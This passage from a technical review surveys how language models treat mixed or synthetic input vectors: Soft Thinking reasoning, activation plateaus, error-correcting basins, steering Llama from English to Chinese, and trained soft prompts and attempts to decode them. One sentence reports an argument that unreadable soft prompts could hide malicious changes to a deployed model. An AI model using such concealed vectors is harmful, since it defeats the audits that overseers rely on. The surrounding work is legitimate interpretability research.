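Backour tested much newer models, from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. In one test he mixed three words with obvious colours, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", with weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, and asked for the colour. On average, 99.5% of the prediction went to the colour of the word with the largest weight.

The softmax alone would exaggerate the majority. Suppose each word by itself gives its own colour a score 10 points above the others. If the layers preserved the mixture perfectly, red would score 5 and the other two 2.5 each, and the softmax would give red a probability of 86%. Reaching 99.5% through the softmax alone would take an advantage of about 24 points per word, so we can't tell from the answers alone how much the layers contributed.

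Backour therefore also measured activations, using 1,000 questions such as whether a mixture of "lava" and "fridge" is hot or cold. Let h(1) and h(0) be the activations that the two real words cause, and h(w) the activation for a mixture with weight w on the first. The recovered weight is

α(w) = ⟨h(w) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

which is how far h(w) has moved along the straight line from h(0) to h(1). If the model preserves the mixture, α(w) equals w. Backour's summary score is 1 for perfect preservation and 0 for a sudden switch at 50%. As a control, he ran the same test on untrained copies of each model with random weights.

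| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

These scores are for the final layer. In Qwen3.5 4B, the score after the first layer was still 0.820, higher than the untrained copy's 0.696, and it fell steadily through the later layers. The architecture causes some distortion, but training causes much more, and the largest models come close to switching abruptly from one token to the other. Whether basins are responsible depends on how later layers treat nearby activations in general.

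The measure ignores any part of h(w) perpendicular to the line between the two words, which is where something new would appear. Backour also compared only the probabilities of the two expected answers, so the comparison would not show whether the model assigned high probability to another answer, such as "lukewarm" for the lava-fridge mixture.

### Mixtures in place of reasoning steps

The largest practical use of mixtures is in reasoning. A reasoning model normally writes out its intermediate steps, and at each one the program picks a single token and discards the alternatives. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, kept the alternatives. If the model gives token k the probability p_k, the next input embedding is

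ẽ = Σ p_k e_k

where e_k is the token's embedding. In practice they used only the most likely 10 or 15 tokens, and the final answer was ordinary text. They hoped that the model would follow several lines of reasoning at once.

Without any training, the method raised average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks by 2.48 points for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and by 1.71 and 1.11 points for two others. It also shortened reasoning by up to 22.4%. Zhang and colleagues reported results from their best settings, which probably overstates the gains. They found that models can repeat themselves endlessly, which they attributed to inputs unlike any in training, so they ended the reasoning once the model had been very confident for many steps in a row. Stopping early raised QwQ-32B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 73.33% to 83.33%.

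The most informative result came from replacing the weighted mixture with a plain average of the top five tokens, which lowered the AIME score to 6.66%. Both kinds of vector lie in the convex hull of the token embeddings, but the weighted mixture usually has one dominant token, whereas the plain average gives all five equal weight.

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) got worse results from the same method on eight benchmarks. They then added random noise to the log-probabilities before forming each mixture (the "Gumbel" column).

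| Model | Always the likeliest token | Ordinary sampling | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.57 | 78.50 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.64 | 82.35 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85 | 82.99 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

To find out why, Wu and colleagues collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B. At the steps they examined, they ran the model separately on the mixture, its top token and its second token. The prediction after the mixture was nearly identical to the one after the top token, and often as different as possible from the one after the second.

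However, most of these mixtures consisted almost entirely of one token. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) measured the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one token has all the weight. For QwQ-32B it averaged 0.18 nats, about the entropy of a two-token mixture weighted 96% to 4%. They also replaced mixtures, one at a time, with their top tokens, and the activations before and after had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. With inputs this similar, a model that blended tokens perfectly would also have produced similar activations.

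Wu and colleagues ran a fairer test. At steps where the top two tokens led to different continuations, they mixed the two words with weights of 60% and 40%. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to activations in earlier layers, to see which tokens scored highest there. For each word, they counted how many of its five leading tokens when used alone were among the mixture's ten leading tokens, which left room for both sets. Both overlaps rose over the first two or three layers. The first word's overlap then rose to 100%, while the second's declined. This agrees with Backour's finding that most of the distortion comes after the first layer.

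Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. Its predictions became confident in the last layers however many tokens they mixed. This didn't happen with random weights, and the effect grew gradually during training. But the model can be confident without basing its prediction on one of the mixed tokens, so this is weaker evidence than the 60/40 test that it treats a mixture as the nearest token.

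The success of Gumbel noise is weak evidence that models use the whole mixture. With this noise, the token with the largest weight is distributed exactly like an ordinary random sample, so a model that used only that token would perform about as well as with ordinary sampling. The gains over ordinary sampling are only 0.4 to 1.1 points.

Feeding mixtures back repeatedly adds another problem, even if the layers preserve them perfectly. Backour followed two competing words, with weight w on the first, and defined u = 2w − 1, so that u is 0 for an even mixture and ±1 for a single word. When neither word has a general advantage, each step gives

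u_next = tanh(L·u/2)

Here L measures how differently the two words rank the possible next tokens. When L is above 2, a small majority for one word grows. With L = 4, for example, a 55/45 mixture becomes about 97/3 in five steps. When L is below 2, every mixture drifts towards 50/50, so 70/30 and 30/70 become indistinguishable. L was mostly above 2 in Qwen3.5 4B and Gemma 4 E4B.

### Blend, single word or something new

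When one word dominates a mixture of embeddings, as is usual in Soft Thinking, models treat the mixture as that word. When the split is closer to even, the early layers represent both words and the later layers increasingly favour one, more strongly in larger models. The output can still look like a blend if both words support the same answer, as apples and bananas both support "fruit", or if the two words are nearly balanced, as in Watkins's example of an instrument from Laos. Mixing many words equally tends to produce generic or useless output.

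The evidence that models treat mixtures as new concepts is weak. Green has a simpler explanation, and Watkins's odd definitions came from one old model that also gives odd definitions when there is no word to define. A stronger test would require the model to use both words at once, such as by naming the two ingredients of a 50/50 mixture, and would use a model large enough to name them reliably from text. These points apply to models that were not trained on mixtures. Small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch to reason with continuous vectors did keep several candidates at once.

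## Whether later layers correct unfamiliar activations

When a mixture of two words enters the first layer, the word with the smaller weight fades gradually over the following layers. Later layers may also move other unfamiliar vectors towards activations that text produces, so an off-manifold vector could become ordinary by the time it affects the output. Researchers usually test for this by changing a natural activation in an early or middle layer by a known amount and measuring how much of the change remains in later layers.

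### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, gave GPT-2 small ten-token passages of web text, took the activation at the last position after the first layer, and rotated it in a random direction while keeping its length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, when the activation had moved by 68% of its length (2 sin 20°). The range of angles with little change is called an activation plateau. Random vectors from a normal distribution had no such plateau.

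The experiment tested a theory about how models store features. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions but probably represents many more than 768 features, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√768, or about 0.036. If 100 features are active at strength 1, their overlaps with the direction of an absent feature add up to about √100 × 0.036 = 0.36. This interference would build up over the layers unless something removed it. A neuron that outputs nothing until its input passes a threshold would remove much of it and would also produce a plateau.

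A commenter on the post argued that plateaus should appear in any model that represents features as directions, behaves correctly on ordinary text and is robust to small variations, so no such theory is needed to explain them. Heimersheim replied that some kind of error correction still seemed necessary, though he had also warned that the plateaus might have a trivial explanation.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated between the activations A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer. They inserted A + α(B − A) and measured how far the final activation moved from its value at A. For pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output stayed close to the first prompt's as α increased, then jumped and stayed close to the second's.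 When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost steadily.

On 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, the jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while in models with random weights the change was almost linear. Backour found that size and training had the same effect for mixtures at the input, so plateaus probably help explain why one word dominates. Janiak and colleagues noted Gemma as an exception, but later work found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

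### How the layers build a plateau

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, followed the process through GPT-2 Large. They interpolated between two activations and measured in each later layer how close the result x was to the two originals:

d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

Here A and B are the activations that the two original prompts cause in that layer, so d is 0 at A and 1 at B. The plateaus became flatter and the jump sharper with each layer. Both effects depended mostly on the number of layers between the change and the measurement, although early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

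Small adjustments at each layer can add up quickly. Suppose each layer turns a relative position s into 3s² − 2s³, a gentle S-shaped curve. A point that starts at 0.40 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03 over five layers, while a point at exactly 0.50 doesn't move. Nearly every starting point ends up close to 0 or 1, even though no single layer moves it far.

To find which component produces the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim held the output of either the attention parts or the feed-forward parts at its average over the interpolation. Freezing attention made little difference, while freezing the feed-forward parts eliminated the plateaus. The plateaus were almost unchanged in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, so normalisation isn't necessary for this kind of correction.

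### Synthetic activations have weaker plateaus

Synthetic activations, even carefully made ones, may not have the plateau found around natural activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder. In the best version, they matched a natural activation's feature strengths, the rarity of its strongest feature, and the angles between that feature and the others.

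Giglemiani and colleagues first used these synthetic activations as destinations, pushing natural activations towards them in steps of 0.5. The output changed fastest after 43.5 steps on average, compared with 41.1 steps for natural destinations and 52.5 for random ones. By this measure, the synthetic activations closely resembled natural ones. But when they used the synthetic activations as starting points and pushed them in random directions, the plateaus were less pronounced than those around natural activations. The SAE's reconstruction error accounted for little of the difference.

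Small changes to an inserted vector, including ones that arise inside the network, may therefore affect the output more than similar changes to a natural activation would, even when the vector contains familiar features in a plausible arrangement.

### Which changes get through

The effect of changing an activation also depends on the direction of the change. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B, using standard steering directions for concepts such as gender and wealth, and measured the effect in layer 40. The response, when measured by the change in the model's predictions, varied between directions by up to a factor of about 70.

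They then asked whether the model is more sensitive to single features than to mixtures of features. Let a and b be the sizes of a change along two directions, and a₁ and b₁ the sizes that end the plateau when each direction is used alone. They modelled the edge of the plateau as

(a/a₁)^p + (b/b₁)^p = 1

After adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each, a mixture ends the plateau at the same total size as a single direction if p = 2, and at a larger size if p is higher. The median p was 2.30 for concept directions, 2.19 for SAE features and 2.16 for directions found by maximising the effect on later layers. It was between 1.97 and 2.02 for three kinds of control, including differences between randomly paired natural activations. For concept directions, p was also above 2 in five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

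The effect is consistent but small. With a₁ = b₁ = 1 and equal parts of both directions, the plateau ends at a total size of √2 × 2^(−1/p). This equals 1 for p = 2 and about 1.05 for p = 2.30, so a mixture needs to be only about 5% larger than a single direction to leave the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect is probably bigger, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from those features.

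They also mention other possible explanations, such as that natural activations might lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, with later layers moving small departures back onto it whatever their direction. Whichever explanation is right, a displacement along a direction the model is sensitive to can persist through later layers when random noise of the same size would not. A search for effective input vectors can find such directions, and some trained vectors do remain unusual in the middle layers.

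### Layers that undo each other's work

Layers also partly correct one another when a model processes ordinary text. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what layers add to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the additions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two additions with that similarity are equally long, the second cancels 20% of the first. Additions from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions.

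To check whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's addition before the next layer read it. Doubling the addition made the next layer oppose it more. When they removed the addition, the next layer often added something in the same direction.

Patrawala and colleagues also examined how a layer responds to small changes in its input. If a change Δ makes the layer add λΔ, the change in the stream becomes (1 + λ)Δ. A λ of −1 erases the change, while a positive λ strengthens it. For the main components of the previous layer's addition, λ clustered near −1 and near 0.5, so the next layer erases some of what it receives and reinforces the rest. They suggest that layers add several interpretations of a token and that the next layer removes the ones that don't fit the context, but they did not test this idea.

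This mechanism differs from the one behind plateaus. GPT-2 has clear plateaus, but Patrawala and colleagues found no opposition between its neighbouring layers. Their test scaled vectors the model had produced itself, so it is weak evidence about vectors from outside the model. The next layer's ability to correct began to decline once they had more than doubled the previous layer's addition.

### Probing activations with a circle

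The most detailed evidence comes from *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, in which Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues compared natural activations with synthetic ones in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. They started with an activation x and moved around a circle centred on the origin:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x rescaled to length 1, u is a perpendicular direction of length 1, and θ is the angle from x. The point is x at θ = 0° and −x at θ = 180°. Passing every point on the circle through a block of one or more layers, f, gave a new closed curve, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)).

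All activations on the circle have the same length, so differences along it come from direction alone. Finlayson and colleagues first tried straight lines, but these included very long activations, and a block adds nearly the same vector to those regardless of their exact position. This kind of correction therefore has little effect on very long vectors, which is consistent with the effect expected from normalisation in GPT-J.

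Finlayson and colleagues measured norm growth and speed along the curve. Norm growth is the length after the block divided by the length before it, ‖η(θ)‖/‖γ(θ)‖. Speed is how fast the output moves as the angle changes, ‖dη/dθ‖. Where speed is low, the block packs neighbouring points more closely together than it does elsewhere on the circle, and they treat these regions as basins.

Three kinds of synthetic activation served as comparisons:

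- **Norm-matched** activations have random directions but realistic lengths.
- **Shuffled** activations take each coordinate from a different natural activation. This is like combining one person's height with another's weight. The averages and the spread of each number stay the same, but tall people no longer tend to be heavier.
- **Gaussian** activations come from a normal distribution with the same averages and the same correlations between coordinates as natural activations. They lack any structure beyond that, such as separate clusters.

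Gaussian activations are the hardest to detect. They have the same average and spread as natural ones, so a rule that checks only whether an activation lies within the usual distance from the average, like the one in *In-Distribution Steering*, should accept most of them.

### Norm growth as a mark of natural activations

The norms of natural activations usually grew moderately through a block. These activations lay in a region of low norm growth with higher growth on both sides, often on a small peak within that region. Norm-matched activations weren't in such a region. Shuffled and Gaussian activations were, but without the small peak, and their norms shrank at many layers.

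If a block adds an update c to an activation x, the new squared length is ‖x‖² + 2x·c + ‖c‖², so the activation shrinks only if the cosine between x and c is below −‖c‖/(2‖x‖). For an update half as long as the activation, the cosine must be below −0.25. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always much closer to perpendicular than that, so the shrinkage can't be an accident, and the layers are removing part of the synthetic activation.

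Finlayson and colleagues then tested how well a simple threshold on norm growth separates natural activations from synthetic ones. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation ranks above a randomly chosen synthetic one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives the results for Gaussian activations and for a second test that uses pairs of activations.

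| Model | Norm growth, layer 1 | Norm growth, best layer | Norm growth, last layer tested | Barrier between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.851 | 0.983 (layer 18) | 0.555 (layer 31) | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.618 | 0.997 (layer 21) | 0.742 (layer 31) | 0.984 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.765 | 0.965 (layer 26) | 0.478 (layer 36) | 0.938 |

The separation is nearly perfect at the best layers but much weaker at others. In Qwen3 it fell to 0.621 at layer 4 and 0.690 at layer 16. Someone using norm growth to check an inserted vector would have to choose the layer beforehand. Each score is for synthetic activations made to resemble natural ones at that same layer, so the low scores in the last layers aren't evidence that the model had corrected the vectors by then.

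The evidence for correction comes from following the same activations through later layers. Finlayson and colleagues inserted sets of 128 synthetic activations at different layers of Llama and found that their norm growth gradually approached the natural rate. The norms of norm-matched activations grew very fast at first, then hardly at all, and then also approached the natural rate. When they repeated the circular probe at successive layers, a norm-matched activation moved into a region of low norm growth almost immediately, and a shuffled one eventually reached a small peak like those where natural activations lie.

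Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as a return to more natural regions of activation space. Dilution could explain part of it, because the inserted vector's share of the residual stream tends to fall as later layers add to the stream, even if no layer removes any of the vector. An activation's norm could also grow at the normal rate while the activation remained unusual in many other ways.

### Barriers between activations

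Natural and synthetic activations both lie in regions where speed is low, so speed at a single activation doesn't distinguish them. They differ in how speed changes along a circle through two activations. Between two natural activations, speed usually rises to a peak and then falls. Finlayson and colleagues call this peak a velocity barrier, and it corresponds to the sharp jump that Janiak and colleagues found between unrelated prompts. Points on either side of the barrier move apart as they pass through the layers. Two synthetic activations generally lie in the same basin, with no barrier between them.

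Barrier height separated natural pairs from Gaussian pairs with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.984 (last column of the table). For natural versus shuffled pairs, the AUROC was between 0.980 and 0.996.

This suggests that the layers preserve differences between natural activations much better than differences between synthetic ones. That would help explain why GPT-J gave so many random vectors the same few definitions. If later layers don't keep two random vectors apart, the model can't easily define them differently. This connection is speculative because Watkins did not measure activations.

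### Using basins to steer from English to Chinese

If basins affect behaviour, their positions should predict how far one has to push an activation to change the output. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, using the script of the next token to tell whether the steering worked. They subtracted the average layer-16 activation on English Wikipedia from the average on Chinese Wikipedia and added the difference to activations from English text. Along this direction they found two basins, one that led to English tokens and one that led to Chinese tokens.

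A push of fixed strength can fall short of the Chinese basin or overshoot it. Their adaptive method therefore set a separate strength for each token, to move the activation to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. If the only other basin lay in the opposite direction, which often meant that the output was already Chinese, the method made no change. The table shows the percentages of most likely next tokens that were Chinese and that were in other scripts. The rest, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language.

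| Steering strength | Wikipedia: Chinese / other scripts | FineWeb: Chinese / other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference of averages | 59.23 / 17.16 | 58.61 / 18.74 |
| Best fixed strength | 68.07 / 11.18 | 74.81 / 8.18 |
| Adaptive, using basins | 69.10 / 10.55 | 77.94 / 6.61 |
| Best possible for each token | 79.13 / 4.43 | 82.36 / 3.92 |

Each test used 10,000 tokens. The team had tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia, so they used FineWeb, a collection of other web pages, to test whether the methods carried over to new text. On FineWeb, the adaptive method produced 19% fewer tokens in other scripts and 4% more Chinese tokens than the best fixed strength, improvements of 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points. On Wikipedia, the improvements were only 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points.

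These gains are good evidence that the basins are related to the model's behaviour, because the method finds them without using the token the model would produce. But the method was compared with fixed strengths, so some of the gain may come from adapting the strength to each token. On Wikipedia, the adaptive method remained 10 points below the best possible share of Chinese tokens, so the centre of a basin often isn't the best target.

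### Do the layers really contract differences?

Low speed in a basin is relative to the surrounding regions, so it doesn't show that the network shrinks every small difference. Other measurements suggest that some differences grow. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) tracks the direction in which each layer stretches small changes most. In two small models, training made individual layers more sensitive but also made these directions less aligned across successive layers, so the network as a whole stretched changes only moderately.

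*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports much stronger amplification of changes at the input embeddings. Changes on the scale of 10⁻¹⁰ that survived rounding grew enormously relative to their original size, in much the same way whatever their direction. Plateaus can still exist, because even if such a change grew a millionfold, it would only reach 10⁻⁴, which is usually too small to affect the next word. But two nearly identical inputs don't have to converge on exactly the same activation.

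"Correction" is therefore best understood as weakening some departures more than others. The layers reduce how much moderate random noise affects the output, and they remove parts of synthetic activations, but they don't pull every vector to a fixed point. Models can also recover while generating an answer, not just from layer to layer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself and returned to the topic at a rate of 3.8% while they were still steering it.

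### From the middle layers to the input

Almost all of these experiments altered activations after at least one layer had run. An input embedding passes through more layers, which the GPT-2 results suggest would strengthen the correction. Backour's mixtures are direct evidence that something similar happens from the input onwards, but they stay fairly close to real tokens. A random input embedding may cause an early activation that is much less natural than Finlayson and colleagues' Gaussian activations, which started with realistic averages and correlations.

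The surrounding text is another difference. In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed all context except the marker that opens a text, mainly to isolate the feed-forward layers. Norm growth looked similar with the context restored, but they also matched basins to English and Chinese tokens using activations without context. In a longer prompt, attention can add useful information at an off-manifold vector's position or spread a disturbance from that position to others.

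Most plateau experiments changed only the last position, so there were no later positions to read from it. If an unusual vector is instead the fifth of twenty inputs and becomes ordinary by layer 10, the fifteen positions after it have already read from it in layers 1 to 9. Correcting the vector at its own position doesn't undo what those positions have copied, though later layers may correct those positions too.

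### Why a natural basin can be the wrong one

Error correction in communications has the same weakness. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, and the receiver takes a majority vote. If noise changes 000 to 001, the vote recovers 000, but if noise changes it to 110, the vote produces 111, which is a valid message but not the one sent.

A language model can make the same kind of mistake by treating a 60/40 mixture of two words as the first word. The later activations may be entirely natural for that word, although the input also contained the second. The steering experiment induces this kind of mistake by moving an activation from English text into the basin for Chinese. The model then produces a Chinese character, although the text gave no reason for one. The script alone doesn't show whether the character continues the meaning of the English sentence.

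*There are walls in language models*, an informal LessWrong post about Gemma 3 27B, describes experiments that forced activations across the gap between clusters for different kinds of response, such as lists of facts and stories. The model's behaviour changed abruptly, and in one case it wrote about a lighthouse keeper named "Paris". The kind of response had changed completely, but the name was probably left over from a factual answer.

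A real token with added noise makes a better test than a random vector, because a random vector has no correct token to recover. If the noisy token's middle-layer activations become natural but resemble those of a different word, the correction has made the vector look ordinary but lost the original token's meaning.

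## Soft prompts: vectors trained to produce a behaviour

Training a soft prompt finds input vectors that exploit directions later layers do little to correct. Because training rewards the desired output, a successful soft prompt passes the output test almost by definition, but it may still fail the internal-state and content tests.

### How gradients move the vectors

Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. The trainer chooses a number of vectors, usually from one to a few dozen, and gives them starting values, such as small random numbers or the embeddings of ordinary words. Training then repeats four steps:

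1. Place the vectors p in front of the token embeddings of a review x and run the model.
2. Compute the loss, −log P(y | p, x), where y is the correct label. The loss is 1.61 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 20%, and 0.11 if it gives it 90%.
3. Work backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which gives, for each number in p, how much a tiny increase would change the loss.
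4. Move each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: p ← p − η · ∂loss/∂p, where η is a small step size.

The calculation runs through all the model's weights, but only p changes. Twenty vectors for Llama 3 8B hold 81,920 numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion weights. Each step normally averages the loss over several examples. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) used eight per step and 2,000 steps. The target can be a label, the predictions that the model makes when it reads a written instruction, or the exact words of a long text.

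No term in the loss keeps the vectors near real token embeddings, so training can move them anywhere that lowers the loss. They may not need to move far. Each embedding in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers, so a soft prompt of 14 vectors has 17,920 numbers to adjust. If the loss is equally sensitive to all of them, changing each by the same small amount in the direction that lowers the loss has 17,920 units of effect. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and leave about √17,920, or 134 units. A trained change can therefore have over a hundred times the effect of random noise of the same length. This estimate holds only for small changes, but it helps explain how a soft prompt can affect the output even though the layers dampen random noise.

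### Where the vectors end up

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts lie in different regions of embedding space from natural language. They argued that comparing a soft prompt with real words may therefore be misleading, and that an unreadable prompt could hide malicious changes to a deployed model.

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a small study on a personal website, describes a soft prompt that made Gemma 3 4B concise. The tokens closest to it were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with cosines of about 0.09. That is roughly what chance would produce. In the model's 2,560 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a token, and its best match among some 262,000 independent token directions would be about 0.09.

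Where the vectors start strongly affects where they end up. In *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024) trained 20 vectors to help Llama 3.2 1B answer questions about short passages. Vectors that started as small random numbers, generated by a standard method, hardly left their starting region. Of those drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the passages' token embeddings, some stayed far from the real tokens and others ended up near them. Every version reached the same final quality, though training took longer from distant starting points. Sedov and colleagues concluded that models can make full use of vectors in regions that are new to them.

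Sedov and colleagues' evidence on location consists mostly of two-dimensional plots of a 2,048-dimensional space. Points that are apart in such a plot are also apart in the full space, but points that overlap may still be distant, so the vectors that seemed to join the tokens may not have done so. It is also unclear which vectors produced the behaviour, because near and distant ones belonged to the same prompt. They argue that the distant vectors must have contributed, since very short soft prompts perform poorly. However, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, found no significant link between a soft prompt's length and its accuracy. Removing the distant vectors after training would test their contribution more directly.

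### The words closest to a soft prompt

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with its nearest token. Khashabi and colleagues showed that the result can be almost any text, and called this prompt waywardness. They chose 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text. They then trained soft prompts for five classification tasks with an extra penalty:

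total loss = task loss + γ · (1/L) Σ ‖p_i − e_i‖²

Here L is the number of tokens in the chosen text, e_i is the embedding of its i-th token, and γ, set to 0.01, controls how strongly the penalty pulls each vector towards the corresponding e_i. The table gives averages for GPT-2 Large. The last column shows how well the nearest tokens matched the chosen text.

| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Match with the chosen text |
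|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One soft prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens spelled out, word for word, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews about as well as usual, although its nearest tokens spelled out a line of computer code. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average, whether the chosen text described the task or was unrelated to it.

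This is possible because each token is the nearest one for a region of vectors. Replacing a vector with its nearest token discards its position within that region, but small trained displacements can have large effects. The drop in accuracy shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% in the largest. Texts of four tokens didn't work well, probably because training had too few numbers to adjust.

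Every search began at the embeddings of the chosen text, and the penalty then kept the vectors nearby. The experiment therefore shows that misleading soft prompts exist close to almost any text, but not that ordinary training tends to find them. Some vectors did end up closer to a different token than the one assigned, and the new token sometimes had an obvious connection with the task. In prompts for grading film reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" appeared in the middle of the computer code. In a prompt for sorting news, one word became "Category".

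The penalty keeps these vectors close to real tokens, so some may well lie inside the token region. They still don't affect the model the way their nearest tokens do, so distance from the vocabulary is a poor guide to how the model will process a trained vector.

### What changes in the text that follows

Kirsanov and colleagues compared how soft prompts and written prompts change the activations of the text that follows them. They used 1,000 sentences, each labelled by sentiment, topic and intent, with five categories for each. In every layer they measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the categories, first using the average activation over the sentence's tokens and then the activation at the last token of the prompt.

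Prompts with worked examples made the categories much easier to separate within the sentence, with a peak around layer 12. Written instructions had little effect there. Soft prompts didn't produce the peak and acted mainly in later layers. At the last token, they eventually made the categories easier to separate than instructions did, though not as easy as worked examples did. They also made the categories of other tasks much harder to separate. A soft prompt for sentiment, for instance, damaged information about topic.

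Kirsanov and colleagues concluded that soft prompts work by a fundamentally different mechanism from both kinds of written prompt. Soft prompts differ clearly from worked examples but less clearly from instructions, since soft prompts and instructions both leave the sentence's middle-layer activations largely unchanged. Training could also explain the loss of information about other tasks, because gradient descent optimised the soft prompt for one task, whereas the instruction was a plain description that nobody had optimised. Comparing the soft prompt with a text prompt that a search had optimised just as hard would show whether the continuous vectors themselves account for the difference.

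These measurements cover the activations of ordinary text that follows the soft prompt, so they don't establish whether the activations at the soft prompt's own positions look natural.

### Decoding a soft prompt from its activations

A model's layers may turn a vector into something readable even if the vector's nearest tokens are uninformative. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) tested this in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* with a method called InSPEcT. They ran Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on a soft prompt and copied its activations from one layer. They then ran the model on a second prompt that listed descriptions of other classification tasks, followed by placeholder tokens, and replaced the placeholders' activations with the copied ones. The model continued the list with a new description.

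For a soft prompt that sorted news articles, one such description was "Sports? Technology? Business? World?", which names all four categories. Descriptions became more accurate as the soft prompt became better at its task, and longer soft prompts gave better descriptions.

Naming the categories is weaker evidence than it seems, because the vectors had already been trained to make the model output those names, which might therefore appear without the model having represented the task. To avoid this problem, Ramati and colleagues ran a second experiment with soft prompts trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the dataset they used, some words are accidental clues. For example, "outside" often appears in pairs where the second sentence does follow. They asked the model which features the task used, and counted how often such words appeared in its descriptions. When a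 clue word appeared, the model also tended to overpredict the answer associated with it, a bias that was absent on average when no clue word appeared. This is better evidence that the activations contain readable information about how the soft prompt works, because words like "outside" aren't among the labels.

The results depend heavily on which layers one copies from and to. A model with 32 layers has 32² = 1,024 combinations, and *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) reports that most of them give complete nonsense. Someone who already knows the task can recognise the combination that works, but an auditor who doesn't know what the soft prompt does can't check a plausible description in the same way.

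A decoded description also needs a control without the soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) studied soft prompts for detecting objects in images. When asked directly, the model usually treated each trained vector as a space, the token it was initialised from. A longer procedure produced a written prompt that scored 12.5 for detection accuracy, but the same procedure scored 12.2 without the soft prompt, so nearly all of the apparent success came from the model's existing knowledge of the task.

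### The same instruction, prepended and framed

The soft prompts in *Prompt Waywardness* and InSPEcT had no grammatical role. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, the Gemma experiment on a personal website, tested whether giving soft prompts one makes them easier to read. It trained two sets of four vectors to reproduce the effect of "Be concise." on Gemma 3 4B's predictions. One set went before the user's message, as usual. The other filled the gap in phrases such as "Be ___.", "Act ___.", "Please ___." and "You should ___.", with the phrase changing at random during training.

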